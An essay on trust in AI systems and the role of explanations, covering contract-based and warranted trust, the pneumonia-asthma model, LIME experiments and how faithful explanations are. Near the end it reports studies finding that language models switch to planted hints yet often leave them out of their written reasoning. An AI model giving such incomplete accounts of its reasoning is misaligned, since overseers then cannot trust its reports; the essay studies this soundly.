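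An explanation could also help people decide whether to trust those responsible for the system, but the list of factors is less useful for this. A refused applicant who learns that his debt ratio counted against him still doesn't know whether the bank tested the model on people with short credit histories, who chose to leave out his rent payments, or whom he can ask to review his case. These details concern how the bank and its vendor used their discretion, and Baier's babysitter example shows why discretion matters to trust.

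An unfaithful explanation fails both purposes. If the bank gives applicants a plausible list of reasons that had little to do with their scores, the officer who reads the same list may rely on the model in the wrong cases. The applicants also have a complaint against the bank, which told them something false about why it turned them down.

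## Trust in a stated contract, and when it is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg, 2021) gives an often-cited definition of trust in AI. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she perceives the model as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. The contract states what the model should do, and the model is trustworthy to the contract if it can keep it. The idea comes from Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, but here the obligation falls on the developer, and the machine does not need to have good will or commitments.

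Suppose the contract is that at least 95 per cent of the salaried applicants whom the credit model rates as safe will repay. The loan officer trusts the model to meet this contract if she believes it can and accepts that she will be worse off if it doesn't. The confidence criterion roughly measures her belief that the model can meet the contract. The definition also requires her to accept vulnerability to the model's failure, which brings it closer to the delegation criterion.

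But accepting vulnerability is a weaker condition than giving up supervision. Suppose the model misjudges 50 of 1,000 applicants, and the officer reads every file and catches 40 of the mistakes. The other 10 still cost the bank money. If she thinks well of the model and accepts this risk, she trusts it by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, but not by the delegation criterion, because she supervises all its work.

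Under this definition, trust also requires perceived risk. The officer has to think that a wrong score is possible and that it would be bad for her. If she were certain that the model could never be wrong, Jacovi and colleagues would say she did not trust it.

They define distrust as perceiving a model as untrustworthy to a contract and therefore not accepting vulnerability to it. A new officer with no opinion of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it. The same is true of the overloaded radiologist, who believes her system is untrustworthy but is still vulnerable to it.

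### Why the contract has to be stated

Researchers often say that explanations help people trust that a model is correct. Jacovi and colleagues show how unclear this claim is by considering a model that does no better than chance. Suppose such a model predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants will repay a loan, and gets 500 right. It seems that nobody should trust this model to be correct.

Now suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. The model is right about 450 of the salaried applicants (90 per cent) and 50 of the self-employed ones (10 per cent), which still makes 500. An officer who learns this pattern from an explanation can follow the model's recommendations for salaried applicants and reverse them for self-employed ones. She will then be right about 450 people in each group, or 90 per cent overall, although the model has not changed.

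The model fails to meet the contract "predict correctly for all applicants" but meets the contract "predict correctly for nine in ten salaried applicants". Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. That goes a little too far, because if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, an officer can surely trust it to be correct even if she has no idea which cases it gets wrong.

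A medical example shows the same need to name the contract. In *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model*, Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues (2023) asked medical experts to diagnose COVID-19 from blood tests with the help of a rule-based model. Very few of the model's test patients were infected, so it could classify 98 per cent of all patients correctly while finding only 64 per cent of the infected ones. A doctor could sensibly trust the model to be right about most patients but distrust its ability to find the infected ones. The study quotes Jacovi and colleagues' definition word for word, but it rates each doctor's trust on a single scale from −1 to 1, which cannot record both judgements.

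A contract can cover something other than accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues suggest deriving contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include privacy, non-discrimination and environmental sustainability. Each contract needs its own kind of evidence. For instance, the number of neurons behind a prediction may be relevant to a model's energy use, but it is not evidence of whether people with disabilities can use the model.

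Developers should therefore state which contracts their models satisfy, so that users do not assume others. The bank's vendor may have promised accurate scores only for salaried applicants, while the officer assumes the promise covers everyone. A written contract would at least show her which applicants it covers.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

A person can trust a model that isn't trustworthy, so Jacovi and colleagues also define when trust is warranted. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, that is, if an intervention that changed the model's ability to keep the contract would also change the person's trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

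Their example is a model with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build better models and better interfaces, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

Someone whose trust is unwarranted may therefore never be disappointed. Suppose a vendor puts the same attractive interface on ten credit models, eight of which are reliable. Ten officers at ten different banks each use one of the models and trust it because of the interface. The eight with reliable models may work happily for years, but they are lucky, because they would have trusted either of the unreliable models just as readily.

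This separates warranted trust from calibrated trust, although Jacovi and colleagues sometimes treat them as the same. Calibration concerns only the level of trust, while warrant depends on what produced the trust. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore hold that appropriate trust need not be warranted. They mention an online shop whose attractive design leads a visitor to trust it somewhat, without much evidence about its products. If the products happen to be about as good as she expects, her trust is appropriate by accident.

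Tim Miller, one of the four who proposed the definition, returned to it in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). He distinguishes warranted trust, unwarranted trust, warranted distrust and unwarranted distrust. He keeps the requirement that trustworthiness must cause warranted trust, so the eight lucky officers' trust does not qualify, even though their models are reliable. He concedes that the model of trust may be over-simplified.

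### A three-step test

Asking users whether they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that follows from their definition:

1. Measure the person's trust.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The more a user's trust in a model changes when the model gets worse, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose an officer rates her trust in the credit model at 8 out of 10, and the bank then damages the model without telling her or changing the interface. If she rates her trust at 3 after a few weeks, most of it depended on how well the model worked. If her rating is still 8, her trust probably depended on something else.

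The test can go wrong if the officer has no chance to notice the change. Borrowers may take two years to default, so an officer who judges the model by repayments may keep trusting it for that long after the bank damages it. In a shorter study, her trust would be classed as unwarranted, even though she is waiting for the right evidence. The experimenter has to give her the kind of evidence she normally uses, such as the repayment record of a batch of older loans that the damaged model has scored.

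### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

A model's trustworthiness can cause trust in two main ways. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the model's reasoning, and extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour. They compare intrinsic trust to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies, and extrinsic trust to trusting her because her past diagnoses were right.

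Intrinsic trust has two conditions. The user must understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match her existing idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation fails the first condition, however convincing it sounds. A person with no medical training may not meet the second, since she could follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing pneumonia and still not know whether a doctor should reason that way.

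A user does not need a complete theory of good reasoning for an explanation to give her reason to trust a program. Someone who uses a program to sort complaints may be sure only that the number of commas in a letter should not matter. Learning that the program ignores commas gives her some reason to trust it. But an accurate and simple explanation gives her no reason to trust the program if it covers only aspects she has no opinion about.

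Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in an evaluation. It requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, meaning one that a model can pass only if it can keep the contract. The test cases have to resemble the cases people will rely on the model for. Suppose a bank tests its model on 9,500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants, and the model is correct for 97 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. If the bank then advertises to the self-employed until they make up half its applicants, accuracy will fall to 78.5 per cent, so the test result, though correct, was poor evidence about the new applicants.

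The measure used in the evaluation also has to fit the contract. If the contract is that the model treats two groups fairly, the bank could check whether it approves the same share of each group, or whether it makes the same number of mistakes about each. Jacovi and colleagues point out that no model can satisfy every formal measure of fairness, so an officer who hears that the model "passed the fairness test" needs to know which measure the bank used.

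### Distrust as a purpose of explanation

Jacovi and colleagues use these definitions to revise the common claim that explanations are for increasing trust. An explanation can make a model more trustworthy, increase a user's trust in a trustworthy model, or increase a user's distrust of an untrustworthy one. In each case, the trust or distrust must concern a stated contract and be warranted. An explanation therefore succeeds if it leads a loan officer to stop using a bad model, even though it would count as a failure in a study that measured only increases in trust.

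Distrust can also make an imperfect model more useful. If an explanation shows the officer that the model is unreliable about self-employed applicants, she can review those files herself and keep using the scores for everyone else. Jacovi and colleagues think that a model that satisfies every relevant contract may be too difficult to build, so users will often need both trust and distrust.

*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) argues that an explanation method also needs its own contract. A method that tells refused applicants what they could change to get a loan should not be trusted to identify the factors that mattered most in the decision. Natarajan and colleagues observe that the papers introducing two popular methods, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, never specified what their explanations were good for. Critics then faulted both methods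 for failing to guide people's actions, which the inventors had never clearly promised.

It is less clear whether someone can be right to distrust a model that keeps its contract. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a certified model to estimate people's risk of illness and then raises their premiums. They think a customer could justifiably distrust the model even if it meets every technical requirement, for instance because the insurer profits from overestimating risks.

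Whether the customer's distrust meets the definition of warranted distrust depends on the contract. If the contract is to estimate risks accurately, the model fulfills it, and distrust of its accuracy is unwarranted. If the contract is to serve her interests, the model may well be unable to fulfill it, and her distrust is warranted. Stating the contract clarifies what she distrusts but doesn't settle who gets to choose it, and the insurer and its certifiers will usually choose accuracy.

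### Mistaken users, unstated contracts and borrowed trust

Intrinsic trust depends on the user's views about good reasoning, and those views may be wrong. Suppose a loan officer believes that people who change jobs often are bad borrowers. A faithful explanation shows her that the model lowers their scores, so she trusts it more. If job changes are in fact unrelated to repayment at this bank, her trust will fall when the vendor corrects the model, even though its scores become more accurate.

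The three-step test would measure a large change in her trust and count much of it as warranted, even though her trust moved in the wrong direction. The test should also require trust to rise when the model improves and fall when it gets worse. Jacovi and colleagues partly exclude such cases by saying that a user's view is relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract. But the officer can't learn from the explanation whether her view does. Someone has to compare job changes with repayments, so intrinsic trust sometimes needs the kind of evidence that supports extrinsic trust.

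Jacovi and colleagues also write that a model is more trustworthy when its reasoning matches the user's views. Taken literally, this conflicts with their definition of trustworthiness as the model's ability to keep the contract. The officer's mistake about job changes makes the uncorrected model look better to her without making it any better at predicting repayment.

For some systems, nobody can list everything they should do. Paaßen and colleagues note that people use large language models far beyond what developers trained them for, so the usual notion of reliability no longer applies. *Meaningful human command* (2023), which applies explicit contracts to military AI, also acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

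One can still write narrow contracts for a general system. A bank could require that a language model's summaries of customers' letters include only claims found in the letters, and test this on a thousand letters. It could not test a contract to "act sensibly in situations we haven't thought of" in the same way. People trust one another to do this, as parents trust a babysitter, so the contract account leaves out a kind of trust that matters more as people give AI systems more discretion.

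Natarajan and colleagues hold that trusting a system to do something outside its stated contract is always unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition does not imply this. Suppose a customer finds over hundreds of attempts that a bank's chatbot translates letters well, although the bank never advertised it as a translator. Her trust is warranted under the causal definition if she would stop trusting the translations once they got worse. But because the bank never promised translation, she would have no complaint against it if it removed the ability.

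Most people cannot inspect a model or run tests, so they have to take someone else's word. Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as one source of extrinsic trust. Whether that trust is warranted depends on the expert. If she tests the credit model and would report any decline, the listener's trust is warranted, because a change in the model would change her report and therefore his trust. His trust is unwarranted if the vendor pays her to praise whatever it sells. The listener may be unable to tell these experts apart, so he can have warranted trust without knowing that it is warranted.

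Reviewing research in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) found that trust in a technology mixes with trust in the organisation behind it, and that people may also trust laws and sanctions to keep AI in check. Jacovi and colleagues exclude trust in developers from their account because it is trust between people, and say that their notion of warrant does not apply to it. This line is hard to draw, because a tester employed by the vendor is both an expert and one of the developers, and her report could track the model's accuracy as well as any outsider's. It would be simpler to apply the causal test to any trust in the model, whoever that trust relies on.

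Jacovi and colleagues also limit trust to systems that the user believes have intent, and they class trust in other machines as mere reliance. Suppose one officer believes the credit model wants to weed out bad borrowers, while her colleague sees it as a formula. Both expect the same accuracy and accept the same losses, but under this account only the first officer trusts the model. Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intent, so on their view an explanation that corrected the first officer's belief would end her trust without changing what she expects of the model. The restriction seems unnecessary, because the definitions of contract, vulnerability and warrant do not depend on whether the user believes the system has intent.

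### Later amendments

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two AI ethics conferences, includes warranted trust among current conceptions of trustworthiness. But other writers have changed the original account, mainly because it leaves out how much trust is right and what a person should do with that trust.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object that a causal link does not justify a particular level of trust. For example, if the officer's confidence barely falls when a recession makes the model much less accurate, her trust is warranted to a small degree because the decline affected it, but she still trusts the model far too much. Ferrario and Loi's own example is a doctor who stops checking a system's diagnoses because the system now displays summary statistics about its training data. They describe this trust as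 warranted but not justified.

They address this by adding requirements. In the trust they consider ideal, a person has a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, the system's trustworthiness causes that belief, and the belief leads her to monitor the system less. This adds the delegation criterion to Jacovi and colleagues' account, so a doctor who has the same justified belief but still checks every diagnosis has only part of this trust. They also doubt that unwarranted trust is always ethically undesirable, because it may sometimes benefit everyone involved.

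Another definition, quoted by Mehrotra and colleagues, calls trust in a contract appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the system keeping it equals the actual probability. This specifies how much trust is appropriate, which warrant alone does not, but it leaves out what caused the belief, so a lucky guess would count as appropriate trust.

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) models people as Bayesian reasoners to describe how such beliefs could change with evidence. Suppose an officer thinks her bank is equally likely to have bought a model that is right 90 per cent of the time or one that is right 60 per cent of the time. She gives the next score a 0.75 probability of being right. After she sees five correct scores in a row, the probability that she has the better model rises to 0.9⁵/(0.9⁵ + 0.6⁵), or about 0.88, and the probability that the next score is right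 rises to about 0.87. Her trust is warranted because a worse model would tend to produce more errors, which would lower both probabilities. In this framework, she then compares the expected value of accepting the system's decision with that of rejecting it.

*Trust in AI* (2022) also separates the belief that a model will keep a contract from the decision about how much human involvement the model needs. The belief is expressed as a score for each contract, equal to the subjective likelihood that the model will keep it. People then combine these scores with the risks and possible consequences to choose a level of involvement, from close oversight to full independence for the model.

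Ferrario and Loi raise a further problem with the example of the model that does no better than chance. Jacovi and colleagues say that revealing when the model is right makes it more trustworthy. But the model still gets half its predictions wrong after the explanation, while the officer who uses it reaches 90 per cent accuracy. Ferrario and Loi therefore ask whether the explanation gives her a reason to trust the model, or gives the bank's customers a reason to trust the model and the officer together.

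## What explanations are for if trust is confidence

If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, there seems to be a way to earn it without explanations, which is to test the model and publish the score. Lipton raises this problem in a few lines, and one can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. To trust a model is to be confident that it will perform well.
2. A model's accuracy on test cases shows how well it will perform.
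3. So anyone who knows that a model scored well has all the grounds for trust they need, and interpretability "would serve no purpose".

Researchers who explain models to build trust must therefore either say that trust is something other than confidence or say what a test score leaves out. Lipton mentions a possible answer of each kind. A person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding had no obvious use. Or the test might not match the real aims and conditions of use, in which case trust could mean confidence that the model will meet those aims under those conditions.

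If explanations only put people at ease, an unfaithful explanation would work as well as a faithful one. The other answer keeps the confidence criterion and gives explanations a purpose beyond reassurance.

### What a test score leaves out

Engineers usually train and test a model on separate cases from the same set of records. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome to be predicted. A model could use the numbers to score well on the test and then fail on new patients. Its mistake would be very hard to spot in the predictions or the raw data, but obvious in an explanation that listed the ID number as a reason.

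A test may also measure the wrong thing. The operators of a website that recommends articles can easily measure whether a model predicts clicks, but they may care more about whether readers come back. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the operators might sensibly choose the less accurate of two models if an explanation showed that the more accurate one relied on features of clickbait.

A model's average accuracy does not show which cases it gets wrong. Jacovi and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that does no better than chance. A user who knows where it fails can still make good use of it.

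A defender of the argument could reply that these are complaints about bad tests. The website can count returning readers, and a bank can report a model's accuracy separately for salaried and self-employed applicants. Where such a test exists, its result is usually better evidence than an explanation. But someone has to think of the test, and nobody would try shuffling the ID numbers unless they suspected that the numbers mattered. Some tests would also be wrong to carry out, as the pneumonia model shows.

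### The pneumonia model

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

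The project nevertheless chose logistic regression. Another of its methods learned readable rules, including the one in Lipton's example, that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The rule reflected the intensive care that asthma patients had usually received. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

A test on held-out patients could not have exposed this problem, because those patients had received the same care. A model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have been right about them and scored better. To measure what happens to asthma patients who stay at home, a hospital would have had to leave some of them at home.

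The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, which they could have corrected, for instance by retraining the networks without those patients. But they worried that the networks might contain similar mistakes that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers did not find such a mistake, and there may not have been one. Still, reading one rule had given them a reason to doubt a different, more accurate model trained on the same kind of records.

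Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. The model has a separate graph for each factor's effect on the risk, plus a few graphs for pairs of factors, and it sums their values. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma rule again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they would investigate before removing them. A doctor can redraw or delete a graph she knows is misleading, but she can't tell that from the graph alone, so this use of an explanation depends on someone who knows about pneumonia.

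### Evidence that can lower confidence

Under the confidence criterion, an explanation is evidence about how a model will behave in untested cases, and it can count for or against the model.

Suppose an engineer has a model that tells wolves from dogs in photographs. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it relies on the background, in which case it will classify only half of new photographs correctly. Otherwise, she expects it to classify 90 per cent of them correctly. Her overall confidence that it will classify a new photograph correctly is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

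She now gets an explanation that marks the part of one photograph that decided the label. The explanation has a 90 per cent chance of marking the background if the model goes by the background, and a 5 per cent chance if the model goes by the animal. When the explanation marks the background, the probability that the model goes by the background rises from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82, and her confidence in the model falls to about 0.57. When the explanation marks the animal, her confidence rises to about 0.89.

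Before she sees the explanation, there is a 22 per cent chance that her confidence will fall to 0.57 and a 78 per cent chance that it will rise to 0.89. The average is 0.82, which is where she started. If her initial beliefs are reasonable, she can't expect an explanation to raise her confidence on average. A researcher who expects explanations to raise people's confidence must think that people start with too little confidence, or that explanations affect them in some way other than by giving them evidence.

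Ribeiro and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They chose its 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

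The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the regions that had led to each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

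| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Students answered the question about the real world by stating an expectation, so the experiment measured trust as confidence, and the explanations mostly worked by lowering it. But the experiment was small. It had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway on a second look. It also included no good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations gave students evidence about this classifier or would have made them doubt a good one just as much.

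In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues did compare a better model with a worse one. Both were trained on old internet newsgroup posts to classify texts as Christian or atheist. The worse model scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent on a new collection of websites about religion. It relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, almost all of them atheist. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such clues before training the better model, which scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the websites.

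Anyone who chose between the two models by their newsgroup scores would have picked the wrong one. Online workers without expertise in machine learning mostly picked the right one after comparing explanations of both models' predictions on a few posts. Some basic knowledge of religion was enough for them to see that the word "Posting" is unrelated to religion.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

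Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A loan officer might trust the bank's model in general but refuse to act on one score because the explanation shows that the model treated an applicant's large one-off medical bill as regular spending. Conversely, a biologist who can see that a photograph shows a wolf can accept the wolf classifier's correct label without trusting the classifier to label the next photograph correctly.

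LIME explains single predictions, and a feature that matters in one case may not matter in another. To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues use a second program that picks a small, varied set of cases, which together cover the features that most affect the model's predictions. People still have to generalise from this sample. If the credit model treats immigrants strangely and none of the chosen cases is an immigrant, the officer may become more confident in the model than she should be.

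Trusting a prediction, as they define it, also depends on the stakes, as Gambetta's threshold for cooperation does. An explanation can change how likely a loan officer thinks a score is to be right, but not the size of the loan.

### Reliability without explanations

Some philosophers think people can establish that a system is reliable without explaining it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue this for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. If people had to check every step before justifiably believing a result, they could hardly ever believe a simulation.

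Durán and Formanek instead adapt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They quote the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people generally take this view of machine learning without saying so, which would help explain why they use it so widely.

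The theory, which they call computational reliabilism, also has to say how people can tell that a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation: checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis: checking whether quite different models give the same result;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
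- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

They add that these sources must be reliable too, and admit that they can't say where the chain of checks ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning, but he does not think a good test score is enough. He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. The network had an AUC of 0.954, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when they retrained it with random labels, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán insists that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however high the score. He also wants evidence from good scientific practice and the judgement of the research community.

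Computational reliabilism also denies that a good score is enough to justify confidence, but it relies on other evidence instead of explanations. Durán argues that looking inside the face classifier would not help, because it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This is right if an explanation only repeats that the curve of someone's mouth led to the label "criminal". But people can compare the explanation with what they already know, for instance that smiling curves the mouth. This comparison is not circular, and it gives them a reason to doubt the classifier that the score did not. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of after-the-fact explanations could argue that they reveal when an algorithm ignores the scientifically relevant features.

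The pneumonia case also shows that some of the other sources depend on explanations. In the rules, the logistic regression and the later readable model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. The models agreed because the records reflected the same pattern of care, so their agreement was no evidence that the pattern would hold for patients at home. In robustness analysis, researchers also look for the structure in the models that produces the shared result. This step could have exposed the asthma rule, but it requires models that people can inspect. Experts recognised the problem only after they saw it in a readable rule. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise thinks that opacity in medical models is a problem if it keeps people from ensuring that a model will work beyond its training data.

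In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more broadly that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as detecting discrimination, which they can often achieve in other ways. For example, a regulator could compare a bank's refusals of equally creditworthy men and women without knowing how the bank's model works. Krishnan is right that explanations are only one kind of evidence. Their value depends on what other evidence is available, and a hospital could not ethically have collected any on asthma patients at home.

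Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a further argument for doing without explanations, which is that doctors may use a validated AI system they can't explain, just as they prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. The comparison is fair if the system has been through something similar to a drug trial. But in a drug trial, researchers observe what happens to patients who take the drug, while many models have only been tested on predicting outcomes in old records. A randomised trial of the pneumonia networks would probably have revealed the asthma problem too, but also harmed some patients.

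Holm objects to the view for a different reason. He takes up an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor may be justified in thinking the system is right, but can't tell her why this treatment is better than the alternatives, so they can't properly decide together. This is a strong reason to want an explanation, which would help the patient make an informed choice. But it doesn't answer Lipton's dilemma, because the doctor's confidence may already be as high as it should be.

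### Why an explanation has to be faithful

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it would have been different had the model worked differently. Suppose the engineer's explanation program marks the animal 95 per cent of the time, whichever part of the photograph the model uses, because its designers found that users like this. An explanation that marks the animal is then no evidence that the model uses the animal, and her confidence should stay at 0.82. If she takes the explanation to be faithful, she will be worse off than with no explanation, because she will raise her confidence to 0.89 even if the model uses the snow and is right only half the time.

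After-the-fact explanations are rarely completely faithful. To explain a prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues' method picks the simple model that minimises

unfaithfulness to the original model near this case + complexity of the explanation

and so accepts some unfaithfulness in return for simplicity. They checked how much is lost by explaining classifiers that were readable to begin with, and that used at most ten features for any one case. LIME found more than 90 per cent of the features that these classifiers really used. This is a good result, but nobody can run the same check on a large neural network, because nobody has a list of the features it really uses. The form of the explanation can also rule out the right answer. If a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no marked patch can show this.

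Some critics think that after-the-fact explanations should be abandoned. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin recommends readable models instead, and Holm quotes her as writing that after-the-fact explanations "must be wrong". Holm replies that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, and still helps people understand gases. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli similarly defends the field's preference for explanations that people can understand over ones that follow the network's computation.

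They are right that an explanation can leave out nearly everything a network computes. A doctor who is told "asthma lowers the risk" can correctly predict how the model will treat the next asthma patient, which is what she needs to know, without learning the details of the computation. The comparison with the gas law is less reassuring, because physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the law fails, while a loan officer usually doesn't know when the explanation on her screen fails.

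Even a faithful explanation can mislead people if it leaves them too much to guess. A heat map may correctly mark the region of a lung scan that determined a diagnosis without showing which features of that region mattered. Holm notes that a doctor is likely to fill this gap by assuming that the model used the features she would have looked for. Her confidence in the model then rises because of her own knowledge of lungs, which is not evidence about the model.

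Language models can write out their reasoning in plain English, but researchers have found that this reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions too, and justified the choice with reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and the researchers planted the hints,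 so the percentages may not hold for newer models or for influences that arise naturally.

Given these figures, a mention of a hint is much more informative than its absence. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a hint swayed an answer at 50 per cent, and the model mentions the hint in 25 per cent of cases where it did and never otherwise. If the reasoning mentions the hint, the reader can be sure that it swayed the answer. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.375/0.875, or about 43 per cent. Even long, sensible reasoning that mentions no improper influence is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

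### Aiming at trustworthiness instead

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, reject the general claim that explainability is a suitable way to build trust. They cite experiments in which explanations made no difference to people's trust or reduced it, and offer three possible reasons. A person's trust may already be as high as it can be, the explanation may reveal a problem with the system, or the person may be unable to understand or use the explanation.

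An explanation clearly fails the confidence criterion only if nobody can use it. When trust is already at its maximum, whether an explanation succeeds depends on the system, because an explanation of a flawed system should lower trust.

Kästner and colleagues propose that designers aim for trustworthiness first. A court might use a racist system because a judge trusts it, and the defendants would be better off with a fair system that nobody trusted. Designers also have more control over how a system works than over people's attitudes, which depend on advertising, past experience and what their friends think. And people who come to trust a bad system are likely to lose that trust when it fails them.

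Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in some context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new system for detecting cancer could therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about its workings. An accurate explanation could make it trustworthy to him as well, by justifying the belief that it works properly.

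But so could the results of a good clinical trial, which again raises Lipton's question of what the explanation would add. As before, the answer has to be that it gives the oncologist evidence about patients unlike those in the trial. The definition also oddly implies that a system can become trustworthy to him without changing, just because someone hands him a report. It seems clearer to say that the system was trustworthy all along and that he now has grounds for trusting it.

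Kästner and colleagues also describe an elderly person who knows that her navigation system is very reliable but doesn't trust it, because she is suspicious of new technology. By the confidence criterion, this is close to a contradiction, since someone who knows that the system will guide her safely already expects it to. She seems to lack the willingness to put the map away and follow the system, and more evidence that it works would only confirm what she already knows.

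## What explanations are for if trust is delegation

By the delegation criterion, the elderly driver will trust her navigation system on the day she puts the map away. Suppose the system now gives a reason for every turn, such as roadworks on the main road. If she listens to each reason to decide whether to turn, she is checking the system's work, which people who trust it in this sense don't do. The same difficulty applies to explanations in general:

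1. To trust a system with a task is to hand over the task without supervising the work.
2. Someone who reads an explanation of each output before acting on it is supervising the work.
3. So someone who uses explanations in this way doesn't trust the system, and someone who trusts it has no use for them.

Read strictly, premise 1 implies that a loan officer who opens one file in fifty doesn't trust the model at all. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, suggests that monitoring may reduce trust only past a certain threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, argue that control can create enough trust to delegate where trust in the trustee alone would fall short, and that it can make the trustee more willing or more effective. A junior colleague may well take more care if he knows that the officer will look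 at his files, but a credit model computes the same score whether or not anyone looks, so the second effect doesn't apply to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi also point out that control itself requires trust, in the control or the controller, so an officer who checks scores by reading explanations has to trust the explanations.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on why and when she reads the explanation. If she has to tell refused applicants the reasons, she will read the list of factors even when she is certain that the score is right. She may also read an explanation of the model before she delegates any work to it. The conclusion therefore holds only for explanations that people use to check outputs one at a time.

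### Before, during and after the work

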